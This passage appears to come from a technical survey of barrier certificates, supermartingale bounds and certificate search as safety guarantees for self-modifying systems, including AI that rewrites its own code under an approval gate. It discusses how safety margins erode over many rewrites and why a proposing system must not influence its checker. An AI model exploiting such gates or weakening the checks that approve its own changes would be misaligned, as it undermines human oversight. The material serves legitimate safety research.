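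*Amortized analysis* uses the height of the pile as a potential. An operation that removes k items and adds one takes k + 1 steps and changes the height by 1 − k, so the steps plus the change in height always equal 2. Over n operations starting from an empty pile, the total number of steps is 2n minus the final height, and so at most 2n. One can think of each operation as contributing two credits, one for adding its item and one saved for removing that item later. An operation that removes many items uses the credits saved by earlier operations.

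A safety margin is a similar balance. A gate could require routine rewrites to raise the potential slightly, so that an occasional rewrite that lowers it, such as a move to new hardware, could draw on the surplus. Twenty rewrites that each add 0.1 would offset a later loss of 2. The program can never use credits it doesn't have, because the pile can't have a negative height, but a potential can fall below its critical level, so someone has to prove that it won't.

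In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake study robots exposed to random disturbances. If a function of the robot's state rises slowly and is large everywhere outside a region, the robot will take a long time to leave that region. Their bound on the probability of leaving includes the sum of the expected rises allowed at each step.

### Limiting the accumulated disturbance

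The continuous certificates described so far limit the disturbance at each moment. Prajna and Jadbabaie also proved a theorem for disturbances that may be arbitrarily large at any one moment, as long as their accumulated effect satisfies a limit. For a system with a single mode, the limit has the form

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> φ(x, d) dt ≥ 0 for every T > 0,

where x is the state, d is the disturbance, and φ is a function that is positive when the disturbance is small and negative when it is large. As with partial sums, the inequality has to hold at every time T. A barrier certificate B must still be at most zero in the initial states and positive in the unsafe ones. The third condition becomes

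(∂B/∂x) f(x, d) + σφ(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state x and every disturbance d,

where σ is a constant that is at least zero. The first term is the rate at which B changes. To prove the theorem, integrate the condition from 0 to T. This shows that B has changed by at most −σ times the integral of φ. That integral is never negative, so B is never higher than at the start, and the system is safe.

For example, let dx/dt = −x + d, with x starting between −1 and 1, and let the states beyond 2 in either direction be unsafe. Suppose that the accumulated square of the disturbance never exceeds the accumulated square of x, which corresponds to φ = x² − d². At x = 1 a disturbance of 5 makes B = x² − 1 rise at a rate of 8, so the ordinary boundary check fails. But with σ = 1, the left side of the new condition is

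2x(−x + d) + x² − d² = −(x − d)²,

which is never positive. The system is safe, because a large disturbance can last only as long as earlier small ones have paid for.

The same proof works if the integral of φ may fall as low as −E, for some fixed E. B can then rise by at most σE, so the system is safe if B starts at −σE or below. In the example with B = x² − 4, B starts at −3 or below, so any E up to 3 is safe. This is the continuous form of the rule that total losses must not exceed the initial margin.

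Prajna and Jadbabaie apply the theorem to a system with three state variables connected to an unknown controller. They assume only that the accumulated square of the controller's output never exceeds that of its input. A certificate of degree four proves that no such controller, even a nonlinear one that changes over time, can steer the system from one specified region to another while keeping it within given bounds. A controller that rewrites its own code changes over time, so the proof covers it without any inspection of the code. But someone would have to guarantee that every version obeys the limit on accumulated output.

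### Where could a finite total come from?

A gate could keep the total loss within a finite limit by recording the loss from each rewrite and rejecting any rewrite whose loss exceeds the remaining allowance. Measurement errors and any losses during the handover between versions would count against the same allowance. As the allowance shrinks, the gate must detect ever smaller losses or reject nearly every rewrite.

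Limiting the size of each change seems like an easier alternative. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a learning architecture built around memory, works out what such limits guarantee. Developers often restrict how far one training update may move a model's behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If update i moves the model's behaviour in a given situation by a divergence of at most κ<sub>i</sub>, then the probability of any kind of action in that situation changes over K updates by at most

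√(κ<sub>1</sub>/2) + √(κ<sub>2</sub>/2) + … + √(κ<sub>K</sub>/2).

With a constant limit of 0.0002, each update adds 0.01, so after 100 updates the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Limits that shrink as 1/i² are not enough, because their square roots shrink as 1/i and have an infinite sum. Limits that shrink as 1/i⁴ would work. The guarantee applies only to situations where the limit holds, and *MMLA* notes that a limit measured on training data doesn't automatically extend to new situations.

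Mathematicians can calculate the decrements in some cases of *model collapse*, the decline in quality when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, study a chain of linear models, each fitted to data that its predecessors generated. Suppose the first model's expected squared error is one unit and the potential is 10 minus the error. If each generation's data replace all earlier data, every generation adds one unit of error and the potential falls below 4 at generation 7. If the new data still replace the old but their amount grows in proportion to the generation number, generation i adds roughly 1/i, and the potential falls below 4 at around generation 227. If all data accumulate, generation i supplies a fraction 1/i of the training set and adds 1/i² to the error. The total error then never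 exceeds π²/6, about 1.64 units, so the potential never falls below 8.35. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same limit across a large family of standard statistical models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Error rose over the generations when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. In image generators, error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced.

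The losses can also add up to a finite total if each generation uses more data than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) considers a chain of models that estimate an average, each from its predecessor's output alone. A generation that uses m samples adds an error of 1/m. The total stays finite if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the generation number t, for example as t². If the sample size doubles every generation, the final error is at most twice that of the first model, but generation 20 needs about a million times the original sample.

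Repairs must satisfy the opposite condition, an infinite sum. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study batches of data that accumulate, where each new batch mixes some real data indistinguishably with generated data. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the fraction of real data in each batch, multiplied by the batch's share of all the data so far, has an infinite sum over batches. If the batches are of equal size, any fixed positive fraction is enough. A fraction that shrinks as 1/t is too small, because the products then shrink as 1/t² and have a finite sum.

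These results show that the total statistical error stays finite when known rules produce each new model. A system that designs its own rewrites follows no such rule, and even an accurate model may be unsafe.

### Agents that optimise imperfectly

An agent has reason to avoid changes that would frustrate its present goals, so a capable agent might limit its own losses. Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved that the option to self-modify does no harm to an agent that is perfectly rational, plans for the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

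At each step in this model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy that will make its next choice. It receives between 0 and 1 units of value per step and discounts value t steps away by a factor of γ<sup>t</sup>, with γ below 1, so its expected discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ). An *ε-optimiser* is an agent whose choice has an expected discounted value within ε of the best available.

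If the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, its successor at step t may fall short of the original policy by as much as

min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ when the agent looks ahead from step 1, so an error of ε at the start can hide a future loss that grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss passes 0.011 at step 2 and reaches 10, the maximum possible value, by step 67. Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come within a factor γ of this bound. In terms of decrements, the agent's discounted losses can sum to at most ε, but this hardly limits the actual losses late in the run.

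Imperfect knowledge has a milder effect. If the agent optimises perfectly but its measure of value is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. This bound is the same at every step. Tětek and colleagues prove similar constant bounds for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent never chooses a successor that is worse by its own standards, so its initial error doesn't compound. The error may still be serious, since beliefs wrong by 1% at each step allow a loss of up to 1.65 of the 10 available units.

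The exponential result assumes that the agent can adopt any policy it can name at any time, that changing its policy has no direct effect on the world, and that no human can correct it. It also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, which can't damage or alter it. The analysis covers only the worst case, so it shows that a guarantee is missing, not that real agents will decline. The most important assumption here is that the agent has to be near-optimal only at the start. At any later point where the current policy is still an ε-optimiser judged from that point on, the loss is at most ε. A gate that could check this at every step would stop the exponential decline, but it would have to compare each policy with the best possible one.

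### A cap on improvement is not a cap on loss

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use the telescoping sum to bound gains instead of losses. They consider a coding agent that repeatedly revises its work, with a quality score between 0 and 1. If round t raises the expected score by at least η<sub>t</sub>, the η<sub>t</sub> can sum to at most 1 minus the initial score, so they must shrink towards zero. For an agent with frozen weights and a scaffold it can rewrite, they assume without proof that the weights set a maximum quality which no scaffold can exceed. The agent's total improvement is then limited however often it rewrites the scaffold.

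Cai and colleagues give a related limit on the number of accepted rewrites. If each one raises the average reward by at least a fixed amount, the number of rewrites is at most the gap between the starting average and the maximum, divided by that amount. With a maximum of 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 and must gain 0.05 each time can make at most eight.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured gains on 55 real software problems over four rounds of attempts. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for the stronger of two models, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for the weaker. But solved problems could not improve further, and those left were harder, so gains would have fallen even without a limit set by the weights. In a separate analysis of software projects, the amount of code changed from one commit to the next declined in much the same way in AI-assisted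 work as in human programmers' work from before AI tools existed.

They also argue that an agent can avoid levelling off only if its gains stay above some fixed minimum. That doesn't follow if levelling off means that total improvement is limited. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually fall below any positive minimum, yet their total grows without limit. The assumed maximum on quality rules out such a series, but shrinking gains alone would not.

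Even where a maximum exists, it limits only how much a system can gain. The agent's quality score might rise to its maximum while a separate safety potential falls below its critical level. The same argument could rule this out only if the safety potential had a minimum at or above the critical level, which is what a certificate has to prove.

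## When steps are random: bounding the chance of ever failing

The proofs so far cover every possible run, however unlikely. If a rewrite can go wrong by chance, some possible run ends in an unsafe state, so no such proof exists. At best, we can then prove that the system will probably never fail. Whether we can prove this for an endless series of rewrites depends on how the small risks from each rewrite combine.

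### Separate risks at every step

Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability that step n takes the system into an unsafe state, given that it has stayed safe until then. The probability of surviving N steps is the product

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>N</sub>).

If each step has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the system survives a thousand steps with probability 99.9% and a million steps with probability 37%. Its chance of surviving a billion steps is less than 10<sup>−434</sup>. Lowering the risk per step to one in a billion raises that chance to about 37%, because (1 − 1/N)<sup>N</sup> is close to 1/e when N is large. For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100 billion. An engineer would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a single rewrite meets that standard.

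With a constant risk at each step, however small, the system is certain to fail eventually. It has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks have a finite sum. A finite sum is also enough, provided that no step is certain to fail. If A is the probability of surviving so far and p is the risk at the next step, the probability of surviving that step too is A(1 − p), which is lower than A by at most p. The probability of surviving any number of steps is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of their risks, an inequality that Steinhardt and Tedrake also use. This gives no useful bound if the sum is 1 or more, but if the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than a half. The system then has a positive chance of surviving the finitely many steps up to that point, and if it does, it survives all the later ones with a probability of at least a half.

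A finite sum is also necessary for a positive chance of never failing. Since 1 − p is at most e<sup>−p</sup>, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. For example, risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave a survival chance of only 1/(N + 1) after N steps. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half.

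Many steps can also share a single risk. Suppose a gate approves only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its proof rules are unsound. If the rules are sound, every approved rewrite is safe. So the chance of ever failing is at most one in a thousand, however many rewrites the system makes.

### The supermartingale bound

A system that loses some margin at one step may also regain it at the next. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. A casino gambler's money is an example, because the gambler can win a round but never expects to gain from one on average.

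Random steps are easier to handle if we shift B so that it is never negative and is at least some positive level L in every unsafe state. For example, if the potential V cannot exceed 10 and the critical level is 4, we can use B = 10 − V and L = 6. Lower values of B are still safer.

Suppose that B is never negative, that it is at least L in every unsafe state, and that from any safe state its expected value after one step is no higher than its present value. Then

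probability of ever entering an unsafe state ≤ B(start)/L.

To prove this, we freeze the process when it first enters an unsafe state. B stays constant from then on, so its expected value after T steps is still at most B(start). Let q be the probability that the system has failed by step T. B is at least L in the runs that failed and at least zero in all others, so its expected value is at least qL. Therefore q is at most B(start)/L. This bound does not depend on T, so it also holds for an endless run.

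In the example, a system that starts with V = 9.4 has B = 0.6, so its chance of ever failing is at most 10%. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2007) likewise uses a barrier certificate to prove an upper bound on the probability that a random system reaches the unsafe region.

The proof would fail if B could be negative. Suppose B starts at 1 with L = 1,000, and a step raises it to 1,000 with probability 99% and lowers it to −100,000 with probability 1%. The expected value after the step is −10, so B falls on average, yet the system has a 99% chance of failing. A gate that checked only the expected change in B would approve this rewrite. Keeping B at or above zero prevents a rare, enormous drop from offsetting a likely failure in the average.

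An example that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use for another purpose shows how much randomness the bound can tolerate. A whole number x rises by one with probability 0.51 and falls by one with probability 0.49 at each step, and it stays at zero if it ever gets there. Let x be a system's margin and let zero mean failure. The function B = (49/51)<sup>x</sup> is 1 at zero, and its expected next value equals its present value:

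0.51 × (49/51)<sup>x+1</sup> + 0.49 × (49/51)<sup>x−1</sup> = (49/51)<sup>x</sup>.

With L = 1, the chance of ever failing is at most 67% from a margin of 10, 13.5% from 50 and 1.8% from 100, and these bounds equal the true probabilities. The system loses margin at nearly half of its steps, so its losses add up to infinity. The gross accounting of the previous section would therefore reject it, even though it has a better than 98% chance of never failing from a margin of 100.

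### Noise that never dies down

That result depends on a margin that can grow without limit. If the margin cannot exceed 100 and a gain at 100 has no effect, a system that starts at 100 is certain to fail, after about 63,000 steps on average. Failure is certain because a hundred losses in a row would end the run from any margin, and the chance that the next hundred steps are all losses never falls below about 10<sup>−31</sup>.

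No supermartingale can give a useful bound here, because any bound below 1 would be false. From the state where B is lowest, random steps lead only to states where B is at least as high. The expected value of a supermartingale cannot rise, so B must have the same lowest value in all of those states. The same reasoning applies to the states that follow, so B has one value everywhere the noise can take the system, including the unsafe states, and the bound is at least 1. Steinhardt and Tedrake similarly conclude that no supermartingale exists for a robot if its motion is smooth enough and the noise does not vanish near the point where the robot settles.

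A guarantee for all time is still possible if the noise shrinks towards zero or if the margin can keep growing. It is also possible if the noise is too weak to push the system out of its safe region, though an ordinary barrier certificate already proves safety in that case. A robot in gusty wind meets none of these conditions, so its designers can only bound the chance of failure over a stated period.

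For this purpose Steinhardt and Tedrake use what they call a *c-martingale*, a quantity whose expected value may rise at each step by no more than a stated allowance c. The allowance may differ from step to step. If B is never negative, is at least L outside the safe region and is a c-martingale inside it, then

probability of failing within T steps ≤ (B(start) + c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>T−1</sub>)/L.

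One can prove this by adding to B the allowance that remains for future steps, much as the deterministic proof subtracted the remaining allowance from V. Each step reduces the remaining allowance by the most that B can rise on average in that step. The sum never rises in expectation, so the supermartingale bound applies to it.

Suppose B starts at 1, L is 1,000 and the allowance is 0.001 per step. The bound is 0.1% at the start, 1% after 9,000 steps and about 10% after 100,000. After 999,000 steps it reaches 100% and gives no information. If the allowances instead shrink so that their total never exceeds 9, the bound never exceeds 1%.

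The bound grows linearly with the length of the run, which makes it pessimistic for long runs. Steinhardt and Tedrake acknowledge that Harold Kushner derived a version with the correct long-run form in the 1960s, in which the guaranteed chance of success shrinks exponentially. But Kushner gave no general procedure for finding suitable functions, and Steinhardt and Tedrake's main aim was to supply one.

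### An hour of balancing

Steinhardt and Tedrake tried their method on a mathematical model of a pendulum that a controller balances upright. The controller acts a hundred times a second, and random noise disturbs the pendulum's angle and speed at every step. The system fails if the pendulum tilts more than 30 degrees at any time during one hour, or 360,000 steps. They proved that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand for a fairly large set of starting angles and speeds around the upright position.

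Their function is B = e<sup>q/2</sup> − 1, where q is a quadratic expression in the angle and speed that is zero when the pendulum is upright and still. At the edge of the safe region q is about 34.5, so L is about 31 million. The allowance is roughly 0.03 per step and adds up to a little under 10,000 over the hour. For a pendulum that starts upright and still, the bound is therefore about three in 10,000.

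This result depends on the exponential form of B. If B were q, the allowance per step would be about the same, but L would be only 34.5, and the bound would reach 100% after about 13 seconds. An exponential function rises so steeply near the boundary that the small rises near the centre are tiny compared with the threshold.

The bound is still far from exact. A standard estimate for a simplified, linear version of the pendulum puts the probability of failure near 10<sup>−10</sup>, about ten million times lower than the proved limit of one in a thousand. Steinhardt and Tedrake consider this acceptable because engineers mostly want to know from which starting states a robot will succeed 99% of the time, and there the proof and the estimate nearly agree. The difference matters much more for a system that must survive a billion steps.

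Another of their examples compares the c-martingale with the simpler method of counting separate risks. A rimless spoked wheel, which engineers use as a crude model of walking, rolls down a slope whose angle varies randomly from one impact to the next, and it fails if it stops. The simpler method counts a failure whenever the slope is too shallow to guarantee that the wheel keeps rolling. With an approximate model of the noise, this gives an average of at least 428 impacts before failure. For the same model, the c-martingale bound on the chance of failure does not reach 50% until 12,647 impacts. It does better because a fast-rolling wheel can get over one shallow slope and pick up speed on the next.

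An earlier, more detailed calculation put the true average at 643,600 impacts, so both methods are very conservative. The advantage also depended on approximating the noise. When Steinhardt and Tedrake represented the noise exactly, their bound reached 50% after only 50 impacts, while the simpler method guaranteed an average of 313.

### A billion self-modifications

Steinhardt later proposed supermartingales for self-modifying AI in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. The post introduces a draft paper on research that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A *tiling* agent approves building successors much like itself, with similar goals, which can then do the same.

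According to the post, new risks introduced at each self-modification should not make up a significant part of the total probability of catastrophe. It therefore rejects statistical testing, such as an average score on a set of problems, for any change that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that represents the agent's goals. Proofs avoid this buildup of risk because, if their axioms are true, a billion proofs are no riskier than one. The post recommends something like proof only for certain kinds of modification at certain stages of development, when the program is changing itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

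In the comments, Yudkowsky said the aim was to make a billion successive modifications without a significant independent chance of critical failure. One commenter objected that the individual risks do not have to be negligible if they fall fast enough. For example, risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to only about 1.1%. Another asked why independent risks should fall at all, and doubted that people or less capable AI systems could solve enough problems for the self-modifying system in the time available. Someone replied that the growth of China's economy had become steadier, and predicted a similar pattern for AI. But that comparison is no reason to expect the risks to fall fast enough for their sum to be finite.

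Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or be able to. He said he would first try a supermartingale. If a possible step away from failure balances each possible step towards it, failures at different steps are no longer independent, and the total risk can stay small over extremely long periods even though every step is random. He gave this as one example of a lasting guarantee that does not rely on mathematical logic.

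Wei Dai asked which random quantity Steinhardt had in mind. Benja Fallenstein, who was working on the institute's research questions, suggested an answer. Imagine a civilisation that controls a share X of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and can never recover if its share falls to zero. Suppose it finds a strategy under which its expected future share is never below its present share. At any later time, its share is zero if it has lost everything and at most 1 otherwise, so

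present share ≤ expected later share ≤ probability that the later share is above zero.

This holds for every later time, so the chance of never losing everything is at least the present share. A civilisation that controls 90% of the universe would have at least a 90% chance of lasting forever. For an AI, some measure of quality would replace the share of resources, and it would have to reach zero exactly when a catastrophe occurs.

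Steinhardt pointed out that a quantity X whose expected value never falls is a *submartingale*. Setting B = 1 − X reverses the scale, so that 1 means failure and 0 means success, and makes B a supermartingale. Fallenstein's argument is then the supermartingale bound with L = 1.

But Fallenstein doubted that the argument helped. It seemed mostly to restate the original goal of having a positive chance of never failing instead of a separate risk at each step. It did not show how to build a system that achieves this.

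Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful because it suggests designs. An agent might take a risk only if it expects to gain information that will reduce later risks by at least as much. A single potential function could combine the danger to humanity with what the agent knows about the world and about human wishes, and the agent could refuse any action that would raise the function's expected value. That expected value would come from a probability distribution that the agent's designers had reason to believe was well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

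Yudkowsky did not see where the probabilities would come from. He could imagine a logical proof about how a successor would pursue its goals, but it seemed to him that statistical tests could support a guarantee only if every case were an independent draw from the same distribution. Otherwise, each change of context would invalidate the guarantee. The thread ends with the remark that not all statistical tests need that assumption.

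The remark is correct, and the supermartingale bound does not require independent steps either, but this does not answer Yudkowsky's objection. The bound requires that B not rise on average from every safe state the system can reach, whereas a test measures an average over the situations it includes. For example, a rewrite may lower the risk on this year's tasks but raise it on next year's.

Small errors in the probabilities also accumulate. If an agent underestimates the expected change in B by up to c at every step, B is only a c-martingale. If B starts at 1 and L = 1,000, keeping the bound at 10% over a billion steps means the errors can total at most 99, or about one ten-millionth per step. The agent's calibration would have to be that accurate even in situations that nobody has yet observed.

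Fallenstein raised a related problem in a later discussion with Steinhardt. Probabilistic methods may be able to verify more than repeated trials can, but Fallenstein could not see how they would apply to a distant descendant of today's AI running on vastly more hardware. Fallenstein also imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to improve itself through billions of changes, using careful but fallible human judgement. The emulation would either end up broken or with different values, or stop long before a billion changes because it could not be confident enough in each one. Steinhardt answered that his real objection was to the institute's work on Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a proof system can establish about its own soundness. He found the argument for studying the theorem very abstract and said that the institute had given no concrete examples to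 support it, while the examples he knew from AI and program verification counted against it. He did not reject proof itself, and had suggested in the same discussion that an AI could require a proof of safety with every proposed modification.

The draft paper left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to accept. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

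### How tight can the bound be?

Fallenstein was right that a supermartingale can be a restatement of the problem. For any system with fixed transition probabilities, let B(s) be the true probability of ever failing from state s. This function is never negative and is 1 in every unsafe state. From a safe state, the chance of ever failing is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, so B does not rise in expectation. With L = 1, the bound B(start)/L is the exact probability of failure. A certificate that gives an exact bound therefore always exists, but writing it down requires already knowing the probability of failure.

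Abate and colleagues extend this result from safety to a much larger class of properties. Their theorems cover *shift-invariant* properties, meaning that adding or removing finitely many states at the beginning of a run doesn't change whether the property holds. An example is "the margin eventually stays above 100". "The system never fails" isn't shift-invariant, because removing the part of a run that contains the failure would turn a bad run into a good one. The solution is to add a permanent flag to the model's state that records whether the system has ever failed. Never failing then means that the flag is off infinitely often, which is shift-invariant. Abate and colleagues use the same method for the property of reaching some state at least once.

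Abate and colleagues combine two proofs in each certificate. A supermartingale bounds the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region of states, and other functions prove that a run that stays in the region has the desired property with probability 1. Abate and colleagues show that choosing the right region can always make the bound as tight as one wants. If the number of states is finite, a suitable region gives the exact probability.

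They illustrate this with the random walk from earlier, now treating zero as a goal instead of a failure. From x = 10, the true probability of reaching zero is about 0.6703. A certificate that covers the numbers below 50 proves a probability of at least 0.62. Extending the region to 100 raises this lower bound to 0.66, and extending it to 200 gives 0.6702.

One can also bound a probability from above by certifying the opposite property. Abate and colleagues prove that a walk starting from 50 has a chance between 0.80 and 0.83 of eventually staying at 100 or higher without ever dropping below 10. Using a larger region narrows the range to between 0.80 and 0.81. This property resembles the hope that a system will become and remain highly capable without ever losing too much of its safety margin.

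*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a different certificate for a similarly broad class of properties. It covers every property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for combining conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

The tightness theorems assume that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and do not change over time. Users' tasks can still change under this assumption, provided the model includes those changes with the right probabilities. If the model leaves them out, even an exact certificate gives the failure probability of a system that differs from the real one.

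Finding a tight certificate is also difficult. Abate and colleagues search for polynomial functions, and higher-degree polynomials give tighter bounds in their examples. In principle, the bound can get arbitrarily close to the true probability if the state space is closed and bounded and if suitable functions exist for the part of the proof that concerns probability 1. But the computation is so heavy that they recommend raising the degree until the available time runs out. The resulting bound may be correct but useless, such as a failure probability of at most 100%.

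## How certificates are found and checked

Finding a function and proving that it meets the conditions for a certificate are separate tasks, and only the proof has to be reliable. An engineer may guess the function, adapt one from a similar problem or get it from an error-prone program, because a wrong guess only wastes time. For the leaking tank, finding B = x²(2x − 15) takes some ingenuity, but anyone who knows calculus can check it in a few lines. A self-modifying system could propose the certificate for its own next version, as long as it cannot influence the checker.

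### Writing inequalities as squares

Prajna and Jadbabaie searched for certificates among polynomials. Wang and colleagues point out that it is often intractable to decide whether a polynomial in many variables is ever negative. Sums of squares are easier to handle, because squares are never negative. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1, so it is never negative.

A sum-of-squares search has three steps. First, an engineer chooses the terms that B may contain. For the leaking tank, these could be all powers of x up to the third, each with an unknown coefficient.

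Second, each condition becomes an equation. For example, B has to be positive when the tank holds eight litres or more, which is where x − 8 is at least zero. It is enough that

B = (a positive constant) + (a sum of squares) + (another sum of squares) × (x − 8),

because nothing on the right is negative at those levels. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) gives the general form, which has one such product for each inequality that defines the region.

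Third, a computer solves for the coefficients of B and of the squares together. One solution is the earlier certificate, B = 2x³ − 15x², with these equations:

- −B = 7x² + 2x²(4 − x), so B is at most zero up to four litres.
- B = 64 + (x − 8)² + (2x² + 16)(x − 8), so B is positive from eight litres upwards.
- −dB/dt = 1.2(x − 5)² × x, so B never rises, since x is never negative.

Multiplying out the right-hand sides confirms all three.

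The computer checks whether a polynomial is a sum of squares from its coefficients. A quadratic p + 2qx + rx² is a sum of squares exactly when p and r are at least zero and pr is at least q². In the last equation, 1.2(x − 5)² is 30 − 12x + 1.2x², so p = 30, q = −6 and r = 1.2, and pr and q² are both 36. For longer polynomials, the coefficients go into a square matrix that must be positive semidefinite, which generalises this condition. The search is then a *semidefinite program*, a kind of convex optimisation that computers solve efficiently at moderate sizes.

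The boundary version of the third condition applies only where B = 0, so its equation multiplies B by a second unknown polynomial. This product of unknowns makes the problem non-convex, so Wang and colleagues solve a series of smaller sum-of-squares programs instead.

Some polynomials that are never negative, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares. But a theorem by Mihai Putinar, which Xue uses, guarantees that any polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitable bounded region can be written in the form above, with squares of some finite degree. So if a polynomial certificate satisfies its conditions strictly on such regions, a search that keeps raising the degree will eventually find one, although nobody knows in advance how high the degree must be.

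Raising the degree is expensive. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the matrix has one row for every product of variables of degree up to d:

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

The solver's work grows much faster than the number of rows. *Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions* (2024) gives an estimate under which doubling the number of variables at degree 4 multiplies the work per iteration by about 4,000. Eliminating variables therefore greatly reduces the work. In one of the paper's cases, going from seven variables to four shrank the largest matrix from 1,716 rows to 210.

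Uncertainty about the system adds unknowns to the search. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) derives the law of motion from data and treats each uncertain number in it as another unknown. A system with two state variables and one input has 11 unknowns, and one with five state variables has 41. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the direct search was intractable for systems with more than two state variables.

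Semidefinite solvers also round their numbers, so their solutions may satisfy the required equations only approximately, and any certificate they produce needs an exact check. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, ran a sum-of-squares tool on eight systems and checked its output with Z3, a solver that reasons exactly. The tool produced candidates for five systems. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another and ran out of time on the remaining three.

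### Propose and refute

Sum-of-squares methods need polynomial laws of motion, which excludes most systems that contain neural networks. The main alternative is to train a neural network to serve as B. Peruffo and colleagues do this in a loop:

1. Train a small network on 500 or 1,000 random states, penalising it wherever B has the wrong sign or changes in the wrong direction.
2. Ask a solver for a state that violates a condition: an initial state with B above zero, an unsafe state with B at or below zero, or a boundary state where B is rising.
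3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data, along with a cloud of nearby points, and train again. If the solver proves that none exists, stop.

The solver is an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. For the leaking tank, if the first candidate is B = x − 3, the solver might return four litres, an initial level at which B is 1. If the next candidate is B = x − 4.5, the solver returns 4.5 litres, where the level is still rising by 0.1 litres a minute. For B = x − 6, the solver proves that there is no counterexample.

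Peruffo and colleagues found certificates for all eight of their systems, which had two to eight variables, in at most eight rounds. Counterexamples were far more informative than extra random data. In an obstacle-avoidance problem with three variables, the loop needed 500 samples, compared with about two million for an earlier neural method. For the system with eight variables, training took 96 seconds and checking took 75. But that system was linear, and the network had only two neurons with linear activations, so B was a weighted sum of the variables.

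A successful final check covers every state in the region, including those missing from the training data. But it proves only the formula given to the solver. Peruffo and colleagues use the boundary condition with "≤", which is not enough by itself to prove safety, as Prajna's x³ example showed. Their linear certificates are still valid, because the slope of a non-constant linear function is never zero and the systems' speeds vary gently, as Prajna's repair requires. The other certificates would need a separate check of the slope.

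The loop may also fail to find a certificate for a safe system, and no search can succeed on every safe system, because the general problem is undecidable. Edwards and colleagues used a similar loop with the strict condition and succeeded in seven out of ten runs on a system with eight variables. They expect training to scale well to more variables, but they don't expect the same of the solver, which has to check nonlinear formulas exactly.

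Testing only sampled states takes much less computation than running the solver, but it is not a proof by itself. If violations occupy one ten-thousandth of the state space, 2,000 random states have an 82% chance of missing all of them. A random state also almost never lies exactly on the boundary, so a sampled test of the boundary condition has to use nearby states. Samples can support a proof if there is a known limit on how quickly the functions can change (a Lipschitz bound). But the samples must then cover the whole space densely, and in nine dimensions a grid with just ten points along each axis has a billion points.

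### Language models as proposers

Taheri and colleagues tested whether language models can replace the expert who guesses a certificate. The 100 systems in BarrierBench have one to eight variables, and 68 of them also need a controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a valid certificate for 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o for 17. They then added a library of solved problems, a quick test on 5,000 sampled states and a final check by SMT solvers. They returned any violations to the language model, which had up to five fresh attempts with up to four revisions each. This raised the totals to 90 for Claude and 46 for ChatGPT-4o. Of Claude's 90 successes, 49 were first proposals and the rest came after feedback.

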